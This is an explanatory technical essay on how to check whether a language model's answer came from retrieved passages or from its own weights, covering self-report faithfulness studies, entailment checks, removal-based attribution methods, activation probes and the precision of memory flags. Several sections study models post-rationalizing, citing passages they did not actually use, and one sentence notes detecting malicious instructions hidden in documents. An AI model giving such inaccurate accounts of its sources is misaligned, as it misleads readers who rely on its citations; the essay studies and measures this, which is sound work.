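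Models without special training also show evidence of privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps an observer predict its behavior on related questions. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models of other families that had given the same answer. However, an explanation could help by revealing the model's general tendencies without describing how the model produced that answer.

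Even a clear advantage on the cross-training test would not show that a model reports how it produced an earlier answer. A model can predict what it would answer without a hint by working out the answer again. It has an advantage over other models because it has the weights that produce the answer, and it needs no record of how it answered the first time. For the Monopoly question, Qwen3-8B would only have to recall from its weights that there are 32 houses.

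In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how removing a cue would change its answer. They used labels from the original model and penalized changes in the model's other behavior, but its behavior still drifted a little. On hint questions where the old and new behavior required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time, although all its labels described the old behavior. Without the penalty, this effect disappeared.

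Guo and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether answers and explanations depend on the same activations. Patches that strongly affected the answer also tended to strongly affect the explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the trained model doesn't just repeat its training labels. But the prompt for the explanation contained the original question, so the model could have reused the same computation to answer it again.

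A test that separates these possibilities has to change how the model reaches its answer while keeping the text the same. Having a fresh copy of the model read the transcript isn't enough, because it computes essentially the same keys and values. An experimenter could choose questions that a model gets right only one time in ten on its own, and add the correct answer as a suggestion. In half of the runs, the experimenter would block all later tokens from attending to the suggestion until the answer was complete. The experimenter would then keep the runs with identical correct answers, remove the block and ask the model what its answer relied on.

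In the blocked runs, the answer must have come from the model's weights, while in most of the others it would have depended on the suggestion. A report based on the text or on working out the answer again should be the same in both. If the reports differed in the right direction, they would depend on state left from answering, as in the cache-copying experiments by Afendulev and colleagues. But blocking the whole suggestion would not show whether the report depends on the model using the suggestion or only on the suggestion being available, so the experiment would also need runs with only the retrieval heads masked.

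## Checking a source report without trusting the model

Anyone who can read the documents or rerun the model can check a source report without relying on the model's account. Most checks measure whether a passage supports the answer, how much the answer depends on the passage, or what the model had already learned. Each result is easy to mistake for evidence of which source the model used.

### Whether the passage supports the claim

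The usual automatic check uses an entailment model. Software splits the answer into claims, and the entailment model scores each claim against every passage. A claim passes if its highest score is above some threshold.

This check can't detect post-rationalization. When a passage agrees with the answer, even a perfect entailment model gives the same score whether the answer came from the passage or from the language model's weights.

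Abbas and colleagues tested such checks on claims they had labeled with their substitution test. If support indicated a claim's source, claims from memory would have scored lower. The mean AUROC over six models was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Three other entailment models did no better.

The paper's explanation, that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, doesn't fit its own experiment. The experiment replaced the true value in every passage, so an answer from memory contradicted whatever it cited. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 answers from memory and for 96.5% of the cited answers taken from the passages. Searching each cited passage for the claimed value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model instead gave answers from memory the higher average score, 0.33 compared with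 0.21. The experiment shows that these entailment models often overlook a wrong date in a passage on the right subject. The argument about unedited passages is still correct, but it follows from logic rather than from this result.

Entailment models can also be unreliable at judging support. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scores with human judgments of whether the evidence supported an answer. One entailment model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a set of short claims but only 0.53 on a set of long answers, where a measure of word similarity reached 0.91. On another set of long answers, the same model was the best of the eight. A large language model acting as judge had no such sharp drops, but it cost about 100 times as much and its judgments varied between runs. A developer therefore needs to test a checker on the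 kind of text it will be used for.

Some "faithfulness" scores count claims that contradict the context, without checking whether the context supports the others. An answer written with no context can therefore score high, because there is nothing for it to contradict. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a standard score of this kind was 0.89–0.90 when the model had retrieved passages and 0.978 when it had none.

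### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out removal measures how much an answer depends on each passage. The experimenter keeps the answer fixed, deletes one passage and computes how probable the model now finds the same answer:

drop(*i*) = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except *i*)

Leave-one-out can register a fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.60 even if the answer stays the same, which the removal test used by Zhou and colleagues cannot. It requires one run of the model for each passage and one with all of them, which takes a lot of computation when the sources are the hundreds of sentences in a long report. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by reusing the KV cache, working through the text hierarchically and using a smaller model in place of the original.

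Leave-one-out fails when the context contains the same fact twice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this in long documents with charts and tables. One question asked for the highest share of voters who had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark's designated source was a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appeared in the text on that page and twice on page 34. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions had at least one copy of the fact outside the designated source.

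They took questions that had copies and that a model answered correctly, then masked either the designated source or every copy they had found:

| Model | Still correct, designated source masked | Still correct, all copies masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Each row covers only 25 to 32 questions, but the differences are large. Masking one place tests whether the model needs that place, while masking every copy tests whether it needs the document to supply the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, neither test shows which copy the model read. GPT-6.1 Sol was still right about half the time with every known copy masked, perhaps because it knew the answer, guessed it or found a copy the researchers had missed. On average over three models, an automatic search for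 copies recovered 78% of the difference between the two kinds of masking.

Attention weights, by contrast, can give duplicates too much credit, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). The paper also warns that removal scores may assign most of the credit to the question, because deleting the question disrupts any answer.

### Random removals and a linear fit

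Removing several passages at once can reveal what single removals miss. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with random combinations:

1. Keep or delete each source at random and compute the probability *p* of the original answer.
2. Convert *p* to a logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
3. Repeat 32 to 256 times.
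4. Fit a formula that predicts the logit by adding up one weight for each source that is present. The weights are the attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights and sets many to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough to find the two responsible sentences among 98.

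Suppose a model has three passages and answers that a meeting is on Thursday. An invitation gives the day, the minutes of the last meeting repeat it, and the third passage is a lunch menu. The model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.98 if it has the invitation or the minutes, and 0.12 if it has neither. The logits are about 4 and −2. The menu makes no difference, so the eight possible combinations come down to four:

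| Passages kept | Probability of "Thursday" | Logit | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation and minutes | 0.98 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Invitation | 0.98 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Minutes | 0.98 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −2 | −0.5 |

Leave-one-out gives all three passages a score of zero, since deleting any one of them changes nothing. With random removals, the average logit is 4 when the invitation is present and 1 when it is absent, so its weight is 3. The minutes also get 3 and the menu gets 0. Without the LASSO penalty, which would shrink the weights a little, the best linear formula is

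predicted logit = −0.5 + 3 · invitation + 3 · minutes + 0 · menu

where each word stands for 1 if that passage is present and 0 if not. The scores correctly show that the answer depends on the invitation and the minutes. But the predictions are off by 1.5 in every row, because a sum can't express that either passage is enough. The equal weights also don't show whether the model read the invitation, the minutes or both.

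In tests on question answering and summaries, the method used 32 random removals and matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and text similarity at identifying the sentences whose removal affected the answer. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. However, it has to be fitted again for each answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids this by learning once to predict the effects of removals from the model's attention weights.

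### Necessity and sufficiency

A system that writes its own citations has already chosen the passages to test. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by deleting the cited sentences and then by keeping only those sentences. If *C* is the whole context, *E* the cited part and *r* the statement, then

necessity = log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

sufficiency = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*)

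The sum is log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*), because the terms for the whole context cancel. In the meeting example, citing only the invitation scores log 0.98 − log 0.98 = 0, because the minutes remain when the invitation is removed. Citing both the invitation and the minutes scores log 0.98 − log 0.12 ≈ 2.1, and citing the menu scores −2.1. The score therefore favors citing every copy of a fact, even if the model used only one. If the model can produce the fact without the context, every citation scores close to zero.

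Chuang and colleagues had a model generate ten versions of each citation and kept the one that scored highest for influence on the model's statement. They also trained the model to prefer such citations. Together, these steps raised its citation F1, which combines precision and completeness, from 73.8 to 79.1 on a benchmark of long documents. This is an improvement in support rather than influence, because GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the statements.

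Results on the same benchmark suggest that, in long documents, the passages that influence an answer often also support it. Llama-3.1-8B had a citation F1 of 19.7 when asked to write its own citations, compared with 68.9 when ContextCite chose citations for the model's answers using 256 trials with parts of the context removed.

### Tracing the change to single tokens

Most words in "The meeting is on Thursday" would be likely with or without the documents, so a score for the whole sentence dilutes the change in probability at "Thursday". Some methods therefore compare the model's probabilities token by token.

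Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and measure how far the probabilities for all possible next tokens move. If *P* is the distribution with the full context and *Q* the distribution without the sentence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (H(*P*) + H(*Q*))/2

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in bits. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For a fall in the probability of "Thursday" from 0.98 to 0.12, counting all other tokens as one alternative, it is about 0.66. The method adds up the results over the tokens of the answer and picks the sentence with the highest total. For the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" contributed most.

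This requires one run per sentence plus one with the full context, or about 95 for a typical question in MuSiQue. A version of ContextCite with 32 removals takes less compute there but is less accurate. Li and colleagues' method improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average across the models and methods they compared. They counted a chosen sentence as accurate if it matched the benchmark's evidence sentence, so this again tests whether the sentence supports the answer.

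If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, they propose flagging the answer as "low-evidence", since the model probably answered from its weights or had only irrelevant passages. This flag would be wrong in the meeting example, where the invitation and the minutes would both score zero. It is safe only after running the model again without any of the passages.

Li and colleagues also make this comparison inside the model. They work out which tokens each attention head or MLP layer would favor on its own, with and without the top sentence. The heads that changed most were mainly in the later layers. Masking the ten that changed most affected the model's output more than masking ten random heads did, with average scores of 2.23 and 1.53, though the scores for random heads varied widely.

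*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that needs fewer runs. MIRAGE first compares the token probabilities with and without the whole context and keeps the answer tokens where these change unusually much. For each of these tokens, it finds the token the model would have written without the context. It then computes a gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to each context token's vector would affect the model's preference for the actual token over that alternative. It cites the documents that contain the most influential tokens.

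On 1,144 test examples in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% after tuning on annotated examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2%, but only after machine translation into English. In one disagreement, the answering model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. Its own citation and the entailment model both pointed to a document about stopping an alarm already sounding. MIRAGE correctly gave no citation, because the document doesn't support the claim.

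MIRAGE can credit several copies of a fact because it doesn't have to delete them one by one. But its first step drops any token that the model would have written anyway. If the model can name the capital of France from memory, MIRAGE will not cite a document for "Paris", even if the model copied the word from that document.

### Ten methods on the same claims

The evaluations of these methods mostly use labels for support or predict the effects of further removals. Abbas and colleagues instead asked how well ten methods could separate answers from memory and answers from the passages, as labeled by substitution. In most cases they wrote their own version of the quantity that a published method computes. These are the means over six models:

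| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's probabilities at the claimed value when all passages are withdrawn (two methods) | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67–0.70 |
| Sufficiency of the cited passages | 0.67 |
| Effect of removing passages: leave-one-out (two versions) and necessity | 0.59–0.62 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |
| Difference in likelihood between memory and evidence (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |

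They also ran the published ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 removals per claim, and its AUROC was 0.507. None of the methods was designed for this task, and ContextCite predicts the effects of removals well. But the effect of removing a passage doesn't reliably show whether the answer came from it, especially if other passages or the weights can supply the same value.

The best of the ten methods uses only the token with the disputed value, usually a year. One version measures how much the entropy at that token changes when the context is removed. A small change suggests that the value came from the model's memory. For a well-memorized fact, the entropy might be 0.2 bits with the document and 0.3 without it. For the day of a meeting, which the model can get only from the invitation, the entropy might be 0.2 bits with the invitation and 2.8 without it, because all seven days are then equally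 likely.

This also explains why measurements taken with the passages present carried almost no information. Once the invitation is in the context, the model gives "Thursday" about as high a probability as "Paris". In five of the models, the probability and entropy at the value had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 with the passages present. The sixth and smallest model gave only six answers from memory, too few for a reliable estimate.

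The average of 0.79 somewhat overstates how well the entropy measure works. The measure did best on that smallest model (0.88) and worst on the two models that gave the most answers from memory, Qwen2.5-14B (0.74) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.70). The average also depends on knowing which value to examine. When Abbas and colleagues scored every suitable number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

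### Knowing a fact and using it

Removing the passages shows which facts the model can recall without them. But a model that can recall a fact may still take it from the document, as Qwen2.5-7B usually did in the substitution test. The entropy measure had an AUROC of only 0.65 among claims that the model could answer without passages, compared with 0.81 among claims that it couldn't. The measure is therefore least useful when both sources are available, which is when a reader most needs it. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it measures whether the model could recall the fact, not which source it used.

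Their negative result for measurements taken with the context present covers only the model's output probabilities, and the activations might contain more information. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes a training set in which each answer could come from only one source. The researchers asked three models to name people, places and other entities from Wikipedia without showing them the article. If a model could name the entity, they deleted the name from the passage, which left only the weights as a source. If it couldn't, they left the name in, and the model had to read it there.

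A linear probe trained on the model's activations could then distinguish the two cases. At the last token of the name, its F1 score was 0.94–0.96, averaged over the two classes. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording of the passages provided some of the information needed to distinguish the cases, but not most of it. Without retraining, the probe was also 92–99% accurate on two other sets of questions with one available source.

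But in all of these examples, the name is in the context exactly when the model had to take it from there, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer's words appear in the context. The same shortcut would work when a document contradicts the model's knowledge, because only an answer taken from the document would match it. The probe scored 0.77–0.81 in that case. A harder test used answers from memory whose words were also planted in an unrelated passage. The linear probe scored 0.72 and a more complex one 0.54, close to guessing. The linear probe therefore seems to detect something beyond matching words, but much less reliably than its headline score suggests.

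When both the passage and the weights held the answer, the probe labeled 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. This could be right, but nobody knows the true source of those answers. A probe that detects matching words would also tend to give them that label.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's activations with and without a document. Their main test used 250 short Wikipedia passages. Half came from before March 2017, so the models had probably seen them in training, and half from after February 2018, as examples of unseen text. Each model wrote a continuation with the passage in its context and another without it. For each of 10 to 23 layers, the researchers calculated

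shift(*ℓ*) = (h_with − h_without) · v

where the two *h* terms are the activations at the last token and *v* is the direction in which the differences varied most. A simple classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the model had seen the passage in training.

Across nine models, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, while methods that used only the probability of the text reached at most 0.60. Shuffling the labels reduced it to 0.5. Choosing unseen passages on similar topics changed it by no more than 0.06 in the three models tested. But on MIMIR, a different set of passages, the method performed at chance (0.48–0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where the seen and unseen passages came from. The main test may also be confounded, because the seen passages were older and matching topics doesn't remove every sign of age.

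Yu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect result would not identify the source of a particular answer. A model that saw a document in training can still read it from the context, and one that never saw the document may have learned the same fact elsewhere. Their method, like the entropy measure, indicates that the model could have answered from memory.

### When a flag is worth raising

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose that 82 of 1,000 claims come from memory, the rate that substitution found for Qwen2.5-7B. A hypothetical detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 25% of the other 918:

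| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 57 | 25 |
| From the passages | 230 | 688 |

Only 57 of the 287 flags are right, a precision of about 20%. The detector's two rates would be typical of an AUROC of around 0.8, so it isn't especially poor. Most flags are wrong because claims from the passages are much more common than claims from memory. If half of all claims came from memory, the same detector would be right about 74% of the time.

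Whether a precision of 20% is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed claim cost *c*. If the precision is *p*, a flag saves *c* with probability *p* and costs 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so flagging pays only if *pc* > 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a miss and a false flag are equally harmful, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are right. At 20% precision, a miss must be more than four times as harmful as a false flag. Flagging at that precision may be reasonable in a legal search where a flag sends a clerk to reread one page, but it would do more harm than good if each false flag replaced a sound citation with "from the model's memory".

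A stricter threshold raises precision but misses more of the claims from memory. A detector of similar quality might catch 25% of them and wrongly flag 3% of the other claims. It would raise about 48 flags, of which 43% would be right, and miss about 61 of the 82 claims from memory. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, no threshold gave a precision above 45% on their main set of questions, so flagging brought no benefit on any of the six models when both kinds of error were weighted equally. When a miss was weighted three times as heavily as a false flag, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 3–7% for two other models and not at all for the remaining three.

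Checking only the claims that the model can answer unaided would raise the share that comes from memory, but the detector performs worst on these claims.

### What each level of access allows

A reader who has only the answer can open the cited passage and check whether it supports the claim, which takes a few minutes. A reader who supplied the document can also run removal and substitution tests by hand. The removal test involves asking again in a new conversation with no document attached and with search and memory turned off. In the substitution test, the reader changes every copy of the fact in the document, including any in titles, and asks again. Answers vary, so each question is worth repeating a few times. Neither test works well with an assistant that searches the live web.

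A developer who uses a model through an interface can automate the same tests. Each test requires the model to generate at least one extra answer per claim, so it is more realistic to test a sample than every claim. The sample gives an estimate of how often the system answers from memory, though the estimate depends on the false values chosen. Once the developer has tested an entailment model on similar text, it can check whether the sources support each answer, using little compute.

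Other methods need the probability of a fixed answer under different contexts, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Someone who holds the weights can always compute it:

| Method | Cost per claim or answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the answer token | 2 runs | Did the model already know this? |
| MIRAGE | 2 runs and 1 gradient computation | Which documents pushed the model away from what it would have written without them? |
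| Leave-one-out or Jensen–Shannon | 1 run per source, plus 1 | Does the answer need this particular source? |
| ContextCite | 32–256 runs | Which sources does the answer depend on, allowing for some overlap? |
| Probe on activations | Very little, after training a new probe for each model | Does this run resemble runs in which only the document, or only the weights, held the answer? |

The runs in this table take less compute than generating an answer, because the model processes a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Abbas and colleagues estimate that their two-run method uses roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to generate a new answer for the substitution test.

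An experimenter with access to the weights can also mask the model's retrieval heads while leaving the true document in the context. If the model still answers "Paris", either the weights supplied that answer in the original run, or they supplied it only when masking stopped the model from copying. To tell which, the experimenter would have to measure each head's contribution before masking anything.
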